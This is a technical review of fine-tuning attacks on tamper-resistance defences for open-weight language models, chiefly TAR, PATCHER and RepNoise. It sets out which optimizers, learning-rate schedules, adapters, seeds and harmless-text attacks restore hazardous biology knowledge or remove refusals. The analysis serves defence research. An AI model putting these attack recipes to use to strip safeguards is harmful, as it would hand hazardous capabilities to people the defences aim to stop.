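Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks with five random seeds each. Each seed puts the attacker's training text in a different order. They otherwise kept the original code and settings, but used the newer TAR-Bio-v2 model at the request of Tamirisa and colleagues.

All three attacks use AdamW and the same biology text, which the defender had also used in training. They differ in batch size and in how the learning rate starts.

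| Attack | WMDP biology score first reported | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 32 | Near chance | Above 60% |
| Batch size 64 | About 45% | Above 60% |
| Batch size 64, learning rate rising over the first 30 steps | Near chance | Above 60% |

A score above 60% is close to the undefended model's 70.5%. The original scores all fell within the range of the five new runs, so there is no sign that Tamirisa and colleagues misreported anything. They measured one outcome of an attack whose results vary widely, and an attacker can rerun it and keep the best result.

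The middle row is the most informative because it best isolates the effect of attack length. Apart from length, that attack has the same settings as one of the six simulated attacks, including the text, optimizer, learning rate and batch size. It was also the only one of the three attacks that had partly succeeded in the original tests.

Even in this case, the extra steps differ from those the defender simulated because the attacker goes through the same text repeatedly. The collection of biology text contains 7,558 passages. At a batch size of 64, a simulated 64-step attack trains on 4,096 passages and need not repeat any. A 1,000-step attack trains on 64,000, enough to go through the whole collection more than eight times.

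Extremely large gradients early in the attack may explain why the order of the text matters so much. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss for two of these attacks (the first and third rows) and found a sharp spike in the first few steps, where these gradients occurred. They suspect that the gradients cause large, unintended changes to the weights, which damage the model and keep its score down. A learning-rate schedule with a gentler start removed most of the spike and made the attack succeed much more consistently.

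This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the shelf, in which gradients are small from the first step. Possibly the first steps move the weights to a bad region, where they reach the plateau. The outcome would then depend heavily on the first few batches, and so on the seed, which would explain the wide spread between runs. It would also fit the low general accuracy that Tamirisa and colleagues found in models that had resisted an attack. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

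Qi and colleagues also repeated the tests with a widely used fine-tuning program from Hugging Face, keeping the same settings. The attacks became more stable and generally more successful. A tester whose program is unstable could easily mistake that instability for resistance.

Defences that aren't meta-learned can also be sensitive to the seed. Qi and colleagues found this in RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise and doesn't simulate attacks. The original RepNoise code didn't shuffle the attacker's training text and had no other source of randomness, so they turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the ordinary Llama-2 chat model after the same attack.

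### The data-loader fault

Tamirisa and colleagues give their own explanation in the final version of their paper. Because of a fault in their data loader, the code that feeds text to the model, the original test attacks shuffled the text only into orders that the simulated attacks had already used.

Reusing an order makes a test easier because the attack begins with the same batches, in the same sequence, as one of the simulated attacks. The defender has already trained against something very close to the attack's first 64 steps, so only the later steps are new. With a fresh order, the attack is unfamiliar from its first batch. Training with one simulated attack in each of 750 outer steps covers at most 750 orders, a tiny share of the ways to arrange 7,558 passages, so the resistance has to carry over to orders the defender never tried.

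The fault should matter less for the comparison of training horizons, because the attacks in that comparison used held-out text, so the passages were new regardless of their order. But the comparison relies on single curves, and the repeated runs give good reason to be wary of those.

After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the attack five times. The runs stayed flat until about step 500 and then diverged, so the single curve that stayed flat for 1,000 steps is a poor guide to the model's behavior in the second half of such an attack.

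These results are compatible with Qi and colleagues' scores, which measured WMDP accuracy after the full 1,000 steps. A model that scores 60% then may well have been on the plateau at step 500. It may also have recovered much earlier, since a score taken at the end of an attack doesn't show when the knowledge came back.

### From "thousands" of steps to "hundreds"

In the abstract of the early version, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the final version, and also changed the assumed attacker and the main biosecurity tests.

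| | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Example of a reasonable attack budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of biosecurity attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Length of those attacks | 1,000 steps, except two of 5,000 | 500 steps |
| Runs of each attack | 1 | 3 |
| TAR's WMDP score before attack | 24.0% | 28.1% |
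| TAR's average WMDP score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| RMU's average WMDP score after attack | 57.7% | 64.9% |

The attacks in the final version were half as long but more effective overall, judging by the scores for RMU, the unlearning method with no tamper-resistance training. RMU started at 31.2% in both versions, but the final attacks raised it to a higher score, recovering 86% of the accuracy it had removed, compared with about two thirds before. TAR resisted the final attacks almost as well as the earlier ones, with about a sixth of the removed accuracy recovered in both versions. The list of attacks also changed between versions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the new seeds.

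The revised claim is much better supported than the original one. At 500 steps, about eight times the training horizon, the repeated loss curves and the benchmark scores both indicate that TAR usually resists attacks that resemble the simulated ones, though a few attacks were much more successful than average. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the same attack can fail with one seed and restore most of the knowledge with another. The curves and scores don't reliably show how far beyond 500 steps the resistance lasts.

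## Attacks with a different optimizer, schedule or set of trainable weights

The order of the attacker's training text alone can determine whether a 1,000-step attack on TAR succeeds. An attacker can also switch optimizers, change the learning rate or train fewer weights. Tamirisa and colleagues tested many such changes in 500-step attacks, and some restored most of the withheld knowledge.

### The simulated attacks and the test attacks

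In the knowledge-withholding experiments, the test attacks varied much more than the simulated ones.

| Setting | Simulated attacks | Test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW, Schedule-Free AdamW, Adadelta, SGD with momentum |
| Learning rate | Two values, one double the other | The same two, plus one ten times lower than the smaller |
| Schedule | No warm-up | No warm-up, a short warm-up, or SGDR |
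| Batch size | 64 | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Trainable weights | All | All, or low-rank adapters |

Schedule-Free AdamW is a variant of AdamW that averages the weights over the run instead of following a learning-rate schedule. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) doesn't rescale the gradient, so a small gradient produces a small step. Adadelta sets each weight's step using the ratio of its recent changes to its recent gradients. During a warm-up, the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. SGDR starts at the full rate, lowers it along a curve, then resets it to the full rate and repeats.

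Low-rank adapters are a cheap and popular way to fine-tune large models. The attacker leaves each large weight matrix, W, unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses

W + s · BA

in place of W, where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full-parameter training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the attacker adjusts only 131,072. B usually starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. The product BA can alter W in at most 16 independent directions, so an adapter attack takes a different path through the weights from any attack that TAR simulated.

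Most of the tests change one setting at a time. The settings in the table and the four kinds of text that Tamirisa and colleagues used allow 864 combinations, although a few would make little sense. The 26 biosecurity attacks cover 3% of these combinations. The five attacks on the refusal models varied even less, since all of them used AdamW and trained every weight.

### Which attacks succeeded

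The table below gives TAR's WMDP scores after attack, each averaged over three runs. Two scores in a cell are for the two simulated learning rates, except in the row for the lower rate, where they are for attacks without and with a warm-up.

| What differs from the simulated attacks, besides length | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25, 25 | 25, 23 | 28, 25 |
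| Schedule-Free AdamW | 25, 28 | 24, 25 | 32, 24 |
| SGD with momentum | 24, 25 | 24, 23 | 26, 24 |
| Adadelta | 43, 44 | 29, 30 | 24, 28 |
| Short warm-up | 25, 25 | 25, 23 | 29, 25 |
| SGDR | 53, 52 | 25, 25 | 33, 36 |
| Smaller or larger batches | 24 to 28 | 23 to 28 | 24 to 28 |
| Lower learning rate | 60, 61 | 27, 30 | 25, 26 |
| Low-rank adapters | 68, 62 | 38, 32 | 36, 34 |
| *No defence, no attack* | *70.5* | *47.8* | *46.4* |

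The biosecurity results fall into two groups. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, with an average of about 25%. The other eight left it above 40%, with an average of about 55%. The published mean of 35.2% falls between the groups, so it doesn't describe the result of any attack. The eight more successful attacks all changed the optimizer, the learning rate, its schedule or the set of trainable weights.

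Adapter attacks did the most damage. On the biosecurity model, the better of the two recovered about 94% of the accuracy that TAR had removed. The same attack raised the accuracy of RMU, which has no tamper-resistance training, to 70%, so TAR gave almost no protection against it. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the better adapter attack recovered about half of the removed accuracy, and no other attack recovered more. The lower learning rate worked only against the biosecurity model.

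Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that robustness varies against adapters and some unfamiliar learning rates, which they attribute to the choice of simulated attacks. Qi and colleagues replicated the adapter result and objected to how the original paper reported it. Only two of the 28 attacks in the paper's early version used adapters, while 20 were variations of fine-tuning on the same biology text. Averaging over all 28 therefore gave little weight to the most effective attack.

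SGD's failure is weaker evidence for TAR than it looks. Tamirisa and colleagues ran every optimizer at learning rates chosen for AdamW, and SGD usually needs much higher ones. The same two SGD attacks raised the score of RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, to 70%, but left LLMU, another ordinary method, at 27% and 30%, about where it had started. A low score after an SGD attack at these rates therefore doesn't show that a model is tamper-resistant.

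### How the optimizer changes the length of a plateau

The optimizer would matter even if TAR had produced a perfectly smooth plateau. In the earlier one-weight example, plain gradient descent took 100 or 1,000 steps to cross a shelf of width 0.1, depending on the slope.

AdamW normalises the gradient, which means dividing it by its own recent size. Leaving out some details, each step is

learning rate × m ÷ (√v + ε)

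where m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is the same, m and √v have the same size and cancel. The attacker then moves by the full learning rate at every step, however gentle the slope. With a learning rate of 0.001, crossing the shelf takes 100 steps.

In practice, gradients differ from batch to batch. If their signs are random, most of the movement cancels out, and after n steps the attacker is typically about 0.001 × √n from the start. Covering a distance of 0.1 then takes on the order of 10,000 steps. If instead the gradients are equal in size and 60% of them push towards the drop, the attacker gains a net 0.0002 per step and needs about 500 steps.

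| Attacker | Steps to cross, slope 0.01 | Steps to cross, slope 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Normalised steps, all gradients agree | 100 | 100 |
| Normalised steps, 60% push towards the drop | 500 | 500 |
| Normalised steps, random signs | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |

Making the flat region of the loss ten times flatter slows plain gradient descent tenfold but doesn't slow an attacker who normalises gradients. To slow that attacker, the defender has to widen the flat region or make gradients from different batches disagree. Since TAR's simulated attacker used AdamW, small gradients alone would not have been enough to stop it, and training may have produced one of these other obstacles. The entropy curves that Tamirisa and colleagues recorded can't distinguish between them.

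### Instability in the first steps

The shelf does not explain the biosecurity model's results. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make the shelf take ten times as many steps to cross. Yet 500 steps at the simulated rates left the model near chance, while 500 steps at the lower rate took it to 60%. The larger steps seem to have harmed the attack.

This fits what Qi and colleagues suspect, that very large gradients early in an attack damage the model. After modest changes to the learning-rate schedule stabilised the start of training, the attacker's loss fell smoothly to near zero without a plateau.

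Adapter attacks may also benefit from a small first step. By a rough calculation, using the adapter settings from the TAR tests and the usual random starting values, an adapter's first step changes a typical weight less than a tenth as much as a full-parameter AdamW step at the same learning rate. This could help explain why adapters succeeded against the biosecurity model, although neither paper tests the idea.

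Other results fit less well with the idea that the first few steps did all the damage. SGDR begins at the full learning rate, so it should have failed, but it reached 53%. The runs behind that average could have varied widely, since two at 67% and one at 25% would also give 53%. The short warm-up left the model at 25% after 500 steps, but when Qi and colleagues repeated a similar attack for 1,000 steps with different seeds, their best run passed 60%.

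A very large gradient at the start could also stall an attack through AdamW's running average of squared gradients, v. AdamW takes smaller steps when v is high, and v falls slowly. Suppose the first gradient is 1,000 times as large as each later one, and the later ones all point in the same direction. At AdamW's usual settings, the steps are still only about 1% of their normal size 100 steps later, and under 3% after 500. The attacker's loss would hardly change, even if the model had no other resistance. This is a calculation, not a finding about TAR, and it can't be the full explanation because attacks with SGD, which keeps no such average, also failed.

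If instability of either kind contributes to the plateau, then the measured duration of the model's resistance depends partly on the optimizer and its settings. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to certifying safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable statement for TAR's biosecurity model would be that it usually withstands 500 steps of full-parameter AdamW at the two simulated learning rates. That statement would not cover attacks that train adapters, even for the same number of steps.

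### A later defence against unfamiliar optimizers

How well a newer defence works also depends heavily on the attacker's optimizer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which aims to preserve refusals rather than withhold knowledge. The defender simulates a 300-step AdamW attack, records the total change in the weights, and trains the model to keep refusing when that change is added. To save computation, the defender reuses the recorded change for up to 1,000 training steps before simulating a new attack.

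The PATCHER experiments mainly used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The standard test attack fine-tunes the model for 2,000 AdamW steps on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. After this attack, the PATCHER model complied with about 21% of harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 51% for a model with only ordinary safety training.

Changing the optimizer made attacks on PATCHER much less successful in one case and much more successful in another. The attack succeeded on 4.0% of requests with Muon, a recent optimizer that rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once, and on 44.9% with RMSProp. RMSProp is closely related to AdamW and also divides the gradient by its recent size, but its basic form doesn't average the gradients themselves. An optimizer's similarity to the simulated one therefore did not reliably predict how well the defence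 would hold.

The mathematical argument for PATCHER does not cover attacks that change the optimizer, schedule or set of trainable weights. It assumes that the simulated and real attackers both use plain gradient descent, with the same data and learning rate, and differ only in their number of steps.

PATCHER was also sensitive to the learning rate. Attacks became more successful as the rate rose to five times the simulated one, then less successful at ten times. This may be because low rates move the weights too slowly and high rates damage the model. A similar peak could explain why attacks on TAR worked better at the lower learning rate in the biosecurity tests, even though Rosati and colleagues found that doubling the rate roughly halved the time to recovery in one pair of attacks.

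Against attacks that trained adapters at the standard learning rate, PATCHER did about as well as ordinary safety training. At five times that rate, the attacks succeeded against PATCHER more than 60% of the time, though every other defence in the comparison did worse.

The developers of both defences propose adding more kinds of attack to the training pool. Tamirisa and colleagues expect this to fix TAR's weaknesses easily, and it worked against the two-stage attack that had broken earlier models. But that attack differs from the others in the sequence of text it trains on, and neither paper reports training against adapters or a second optimizer. A larger pool also leaves fewer training steps for each attack. If each of TAR's 750 outer steps simulates one attack, each attack gets an average of about 125 steps in a pool of six and about 31 in a pool of 24.

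## Attacks that use data the defence never saw

TAR's simulated attackers all train on text that the defender has collected. A real attacker could find other text on the withheld subject, combine it with harmless text, or train on harmless text alone. In 500-step tests, the biosecurity model resisted new biology text well. It resisted a combination of biology and harmless text only after Tamirisa and colleagues added that attack to the training pool. Qi and colleagues restored most of the withheld knowledge using only text from the retain set, which is supposed to represent what the model is allowed to know.

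### New text on the withheld subject

The simulated biosecurity attacks used two collections of biology text. Tamirisa and colleagues built the first from biology passages in the Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. They had another language model label each passage as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 passages on cellular biology went into the forget set and the other 42,426 into the retain set. The second collection, the Camel AI biology dataset, went entirely into the forget set.

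The test on new text used the WMDP project's own biosecurity forget set, which no simulated attack had included. This was a demanding choice because Li and colleagues compiled the text to cover the knowledge that WMDP tests. At 598,933 passages, the set is also much larger than the cellular biology set. A 500-step attack at a batch size of 64 gets through about 5% of it without repeating a passage, whereas the same attack goes through the cellular biology passages more than four times.

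Both attacks with the new text left the model at 30% or below on WMDP. They differed from the simulated attacks only in the text and the number of steps, so the results are good evidence that TAR's resistance isn't tied to particular passages. The comparison of training horizons also used held-out text, and its plateaus are good evidence for the same conclusion.

Still, only two of the 26 attacks used data the defence never saw. Neither was on chemistry or cybersecurity, because Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't find held-out text of similar quality for those subjects. Their attacks on the chemistry model used the same private collection in training and testing, and those on the cybersecurity model used the same 18,000 or so write-ups of hacking competitions. The low average scores after attack for these subjects therefore don't show how well the models would resist training on hazardous text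 from another source.

Using text the defence never saw doesn't always make an attack stronger. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that the success of relearning varies a lot when the attacker's text differs in format from the text used for unlearning, even if both contain the same information. An attack could therefore fail because its text is a poor fit for the model rather than because the defence is strong. Running the same attack on a model with a weaker defence helps to distinguish these two explanations, and Tamirisa and colleagues did this with several ordinary unlearning methods.

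### Combining harmless and hazardous text

The two-stage attack that broke early versions of TAR uses both retain-set text and biology text. The 64-step version that Tamirisa and colleagues added to the training pool starts with retain-set text and switches to biology text at a random point, on average about two-thirds of the way through.

The final version of their paper repeats the comparison of models trained with and without this attack, using tests of 500 steps instead of 1,000. The last column below is calculated from the other two, given that two of the 26 test attacks were of this type.

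| Training pool | Average WMDP score, all 26 attacks | Two-stage attacks | Other 24 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two-stage attack | 44.9% | 58.7% | 43.8% |
| With the two-stage attack | 35.2% | 29.7% | 35.7% |

Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that developers can patch specific weaknesses in TAR, and the results support them. Training on a 64-step version of an attack lowered the score after the 500-step version by 29 points. According to an appendix, the test attacks ran the stages in the opposite order from training, with 200 steps of biology text followed by 300 of retain-set text. If so, the patch worked against a different sequence as well as a longer attack. It also lowered the average score after the other 24 attacks by about eight points, so the model had learned more than how to resist one sequence.

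The unpatched model failed against a two-stage attack that used only text its defender already had. The defender had simulated attacks on the same biology text and used the retain set to preserve the model's general abilities. The attack combined the two sources in a new way and took the score to 58.7%. The patched model's 29.7% shows how well TAR works once its developers have found and fixed a gap. The 58.7% is the better guide to gaps they haven't found, and attackers can keep looking for those after release, when the developer can no longer patch the downloaded copies.

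Tamirisa and colleagues report results for one model of each kind, so some of the difference could come from chance in training. A 29-point gap is probably too large to be chance alone, but the eight-point improvement on the other attacks is less certain.

### Training on text about something else

In the economics test described earlier, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the models on the text for two epochs at a tenth of the lower simulated learning rate. The biosecurity model recovered almost none of the withheld knowledge. The chemistry model's economics score rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, while its WMDP score fell from 28.4% to 27.5%.

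This is reassuring for ordinary users, but the fine-tuning wasn't meant to recover the withheld knowledge. Qi and colleagues did try to recover it, by fine-tuning the biosecurity model for 1,000 steps on the Pile passages from the retain set. They used the lower simulated learning rate, but with a gentler start and a gradual decline in the rate. The model largely recovered its WMDP biology score with both the original TAR code and their own.

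| Text | Length | Learning rate | WMDP biology score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Two passes | A tenth of the lower simulated rate | 30.1% |
| Cellular biology | 500 steps | A tenth of the lower simulated rate | 60–61% |
| Retain set (Tamirisa and colleagues) | 500 steps | Both simulated rates, constant | 30% or below |
| Retain set (Qi and colleagues) | 1,000 steps | Lower simulated rate, gentle start and decline | Largely recovered |

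The low learning rate can't fully explain why economics text had so little effect, since cellular biology text at the same rate took the score to about 60%. Subject matter probably made much of the difference, although the two runs also used different optimizers and may have differed in length.

The two retain-set results are harder to reconcile. Tamirisa and colleagues had included attacks using only retain-set text among their 26 tests, and these failed. Qi and colleagues ran theirs for twice as long with a gentler schedule, and it worked. They also found that schedule very effective with cellular biology text, so it may matter more here than the extra steps, but they didn't test the two changes separately. Either way, a tester who tries new data only with the settings used in the simulated attacks can badly underestimate how effective attacks using that data can be.

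Retain-set text was also much closer to the withheld material than economics text was, because it was still biology and came from the same collection as some of the forget set. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, found that every kind of harmless text it tested could reverse some unlearning, but text that overlapped more with the unlearned material was more effective. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that the overlooked cause is syntax, meaning the way sentences are built. On either account, retain-set biology text should be more dangerous than economics text.

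### Suppressed or removed?

Training on text that doesn't contain a fact can't restore that fact to a model's weights once it has been removed. If such training brings the fact back, the fact must have been in the weights all along, and the defence had only stopped the model from using it. Qi and colleagues make this argument about TAR and warn against describing such defences as "unlearning" when the information may still be there.

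Their argument depends on the retain set containing none of the withheld knowledge, which is hard to guarantee. A language model sorted the passages, and it could easily have put some facts about cells in the wrong set. The other part of TAR's retain set, a collection of instructions and answers, contained a significant amount of forget-set material in the first release. Tamirisa and colleagues blame this for that model's high scores on WMDP questions asked in chat format. Qi and colleagues' retain-set attack targeted the retrained model and used only the Pile passages, but even perfectly sorted passages might help a model infer related facts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* raises the possibility that, where the two kinds of knowledge are closely entangled, training on the retain set teaches the forget set again.

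The clearest test would be to give the same harmless text to a model that had never learned the hazardous material. If that model's score stayed low while the defended model's rose, the knowledge must have come from the defended model's weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* uses a model retrained without the forget set as its ideal comparison. For Llama-3, this would mean repeating the original training without the hazardous text, which would take far more compute than any of the attacks.

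Other results suggest that relearning is unlikely to explain the whole recovery. Qi and colleagues found that, with some settings and seeds, training on biology passages also restored the biosecurity model's scores on chemistry and cybersecurity. Biology passages can hardly have taught it about computer security. TAR wasn't meant to withhold cybersecurity knowledge from this model, so the recovery there shows only that accidental damage was reversible. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that in models made to forget both biology and cybersecurity, fine-tuning on forget-set text from one subject restored knowledge of the other.

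The evidence of suppression is even stronger for RMU, an ordinary unlearning method. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples. They also raised its WMDP biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model, by cancelling certain directions in its internal states. Because this second experiment did not change any weights, the knowledge must already have been in the model.

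*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) introduces a later meta-learned method and reports that it outperforms TAR. The paper hypothesises that ordinary unlearning may leave the parts of the network that hold the knowledge dormant, where gradients can't reach them. A simulated attack would reactivate those parts, so the defender could then weaken them. TAR might therefore be expected to remove more knowledge than RMU does. If the hypothesis is right, Qi and colleagues' result means that TAR's training left a good deal of the knowledge in place.

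The biosecurity model also behaves more like a model that has lost access to its knowledge than one that is missing a few facts. When asked "What is microbiology?", it produced a string of unrelated words and code fragments. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. Training on ordinary text could repair this general damage and bring back the hazardous knowledge along with everything else. That would explain how text with no hazardous content can work as an attack, although Qi and colleagues didn't test this.

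An attacker would need text containing the knowledge to restore it if it were gone, but if it is only suppressed, any text that undoes the suppression will work. The defender can't list all such text in advance. It should be possible to resist these attacks better than TAR does. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests several unlearning methods by retraining each model on its exact retain set, at a learning rate high enough to fit that set well, and finds that some methods resist this retraining much better than others.

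Removing information about a task wouldn't be enough, however, because a model that holds none can still learn the task in a single step, as the one-weight example from Rosati and colleagues showed. Even filtering hazardous text out before the original training leaves a model that can learn the subject later. *DETER* (2026) found that actively suppressing the subject during that training made it harder to learn than filtering alone did.

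### The refusal experiment

TAR's refusal models are another example of resistance failing to carry over to new data. The simulated attackers trained on answers that human raters had rejected in an Anthropic dialogue dataset. By the end of the defender's training, the model almost always preferred a refusal to the harmful answer throughout the 64-step simulated attack.

The test attacks used conversations from a different dataset, Toxic-DPO. Four of the five lasted about 170 steps, and the fifth, which used smaller batches, lasted about 340. They left the TAR model only a little safer than the ordinary Llama model, with jailbreaks succeeding 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the Llama model.

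After the attacks, the success rate was less than nine points lower for the TAR model than for the ordinary one. These final rates matter more to someone who wants harmful answers than the increases do. The attacks raised the rate by 32.5 points for the TAR model and 57.8 for the ordinary one, a larger gap because the TAR model's rate was already much higher before the attacks.

Attack length was probably not the main cause. Four of the attacks were less than three times as long as the simulated ones, and TAR's knowledge-withholding models usually resisted attacks for nearly eight times the training horizon. Unusual settings are also an unlikely explanation, because every test used AdamW and trained all the weights, at learning rates within the range the defender had simulated.

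The new conversations are therefore a strong possible explanation, though not the only one. The refusal model had only 100 outer steps of tamper-resistance training, compared with 750 for the knowledge models, and then another 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning to improve its conversation, which may have weakened the defence. Its training also rewarded it for preferring a particular refusal to a particular harmful answer, which doesn't guarantee that it will resist the jailbreak prompts used in the test. Attacking the model for 170 steps with unused conversations from the Anthropic dataset would show how much the change of data mattered, but Tamirisa and colleagues don't report such a test.

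They also did not test the refusal model against fine-tuning on harmless data, which can remove refusals too. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise model on 100 examples with no harmful questions or answers, it largely went back to answering harmful requests.

Hossain and colleagues later tested TAR's refusal training independently on three models. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, searched 40 combinations of settings for each attack, and counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's general accuracy. TAR reduced the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models.

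They also adjusted the defence's own settings to resist a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. This helped somewhat, lowering the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defence still scored at least 0.82. That attack allowed both more steps and a larger share of harmful examples, so the comparison can't show which of the two defeated the defence.

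## Attacks of thousands of steps

The only direct evidence on TAR beyond 1,000 steps is a pair of 5,000-step attacks on the biosecurity model, which appear in the early version of the paper but not the final one. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack once and reported that the defence withstood attacks of this length even on held-out text. Repeated runs of a 1,000-step attack diverged so much that a single run of each 5,000-step attack is a poor guide to what further runs would do.

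Nobody appears to have published a measurement of TAR at this length since, and there is none for MLAC. Among defences that simulate many steps, PATCHER has the nearest result. In the 2,000-step test described earlier, some of its resistance carried over to an attack nearly seven times as long as the simulated one. The remaining evidence comes from defences that simulate one step or none, and from models trained without the hazardous text.

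### How defences represent a future attacker

The survey by Zloczower and colleagues covers fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and reduces them to four templates. All four start from an alignment loss, L_align, which adds a safety term (refusing harmful requests) to a capability term (answering harmless ones well). The templates differ in how they represent the future attack.

Some defences aim for a robust basin, a region of weights in which the model keeps refusing after any sufficiently small change to its weights or internal states. Others, such as RepNoise, try to remove useful information from the model's internal states on harmful text. A coupling trap ties harmful learning to general damage to the model, without simulating an attack. SDD, for example, trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that training this habit away should also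 damage its ability to follow instructions.

TAR and MLAC use the look-ahead template:

L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

D_h is a set of harmful text, θ′ is the set of weights after the simulated attack, R is a penalty on those weights, and λ scales the penalty. The defender chooses the simulated attack and the penalty. The attack can be a single gradient step, a run of K steps, or a small weight patch that a second network has learned to produce. Defences meant to obstruct learning, which Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, use a penalty that is high when the attacked model has learned from the harmful text. In self-destruction defences, the penalty is high when the attacked model still works on harmless tasks.

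| Defence | Simulated attack | What the defender wants at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Several steps | High loss on the blocked task |
| TAR, withholding knowledge | 64 steps | High entropy on forget-set text |
| TAR, preserving refusals | 64 steps | A preference for refusing |
| Antibody | One step | A generic refusal that is still likely |
| Booster | One step | Little fall in the loss on harmful answers |
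| CTRAP | One step | A fixed error token in reply to ordinary dialogue |

(MLAC and TAR apply their penalties at points along the simulated attack as well as at its end.)

Booster shows how little a one-step simulation constrains. Its simulated step has a fixed length, α, and follows the gradient, g, of the loss on harmful answers, L_h:

θ′ = θ − α · g/‖g‖

The penalty is the resulting fall in loss, L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′), which for a small step is about α‖g‖. Booster therefore penalises the steepness of the loss at the released weights. In the earlier example of a shelf followed by a drop, this would flatten the near end of the shelf, but the defender would learn nothing about the shelf's width beyond a distance of α. A 64-step simulation at least tests the loss over the distance that 64 steps cover.

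CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, but then trains the resulting model to output the error token. This is meant to leave an attacker who keeps going in the same direction with a model that is useless for any task. The defender checks for that collapse only one step from the released weights.

### Continuing one attack for 3,375 steps

To test what happens when an attacker keeps going, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defences to each of four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. The six were three robust-basin defences (Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning), two look-ahead defences (Booster and CTRAP) and one coupling trap (SDD).

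The attack fine-tuned adapters for 3,375 steps, making three passes through 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers. It was run on each defended model and on the four undefended originals at three peak learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. For harmfulness, an automated judge scored how useful the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests would be to the person asking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability was the model's average accuracy on four general multiple-choice tests totaling 600 questions.

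Harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release in all 72 defended runs. The mean rise was 0.372, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. Because some of these rises were small, comparison with undefended models is a better test of the defences. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the undefended model reached 0.528 and the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, so by the end the defences made practically no difference.

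Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases the defences delay malicious fine-tuning instead of preventing it. The delay was often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data (the first 1,125 steps), over the same range of steps as in the undefended model.

The results for particular defences varied more than the overall count suggests. These runs all used the highest learning rate:

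| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 at release, 0.393 at end | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 at release, 0.521 at end | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, 0.241 at end | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

The result for Vaccine on Llama-2 is the worst for a defender, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, capability fell to roughly chance level, and harmfulness fell from its peak. An attacker watching these scores could stop early and keep the more harmful version, so the final score understates what the attack achieved.

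VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the pattern. VAA finds the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under harmful fine-tuning, then emphasizes them while training the model to withstand changes to its weights. On Zephyr, harmfulness stayed below 0.07 at every checkpoint and learning rate. But the defended model scored only 0.425 for capability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. The judge scores how useful an answer is, so a model that answers everything badly will look less harmful. General damage to the model may therefore explain part of the low harmfulness, as it seems to for TAR, but the experiment doesn't separate this from real resistance. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the attack made only three passes through the data, and that VAA might fail under a longer one.

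The number of steps overstates how much training took place late in the attack. The learning rate rose over the first 337 steps and then declined along a cosine curve. If it declined to zero, as is usual with this schedule, the learning rates summed over the whole run equal about 1,700 steps at the peak rate, and the last third of the steps contributed only about 7% of that sum. A curve that levels off near the end may therefore reflect the schedule as much as the defence. Early results are also affected, because a model that looks resistant at step 30 has been trained at only a small fraction of the peak rate.

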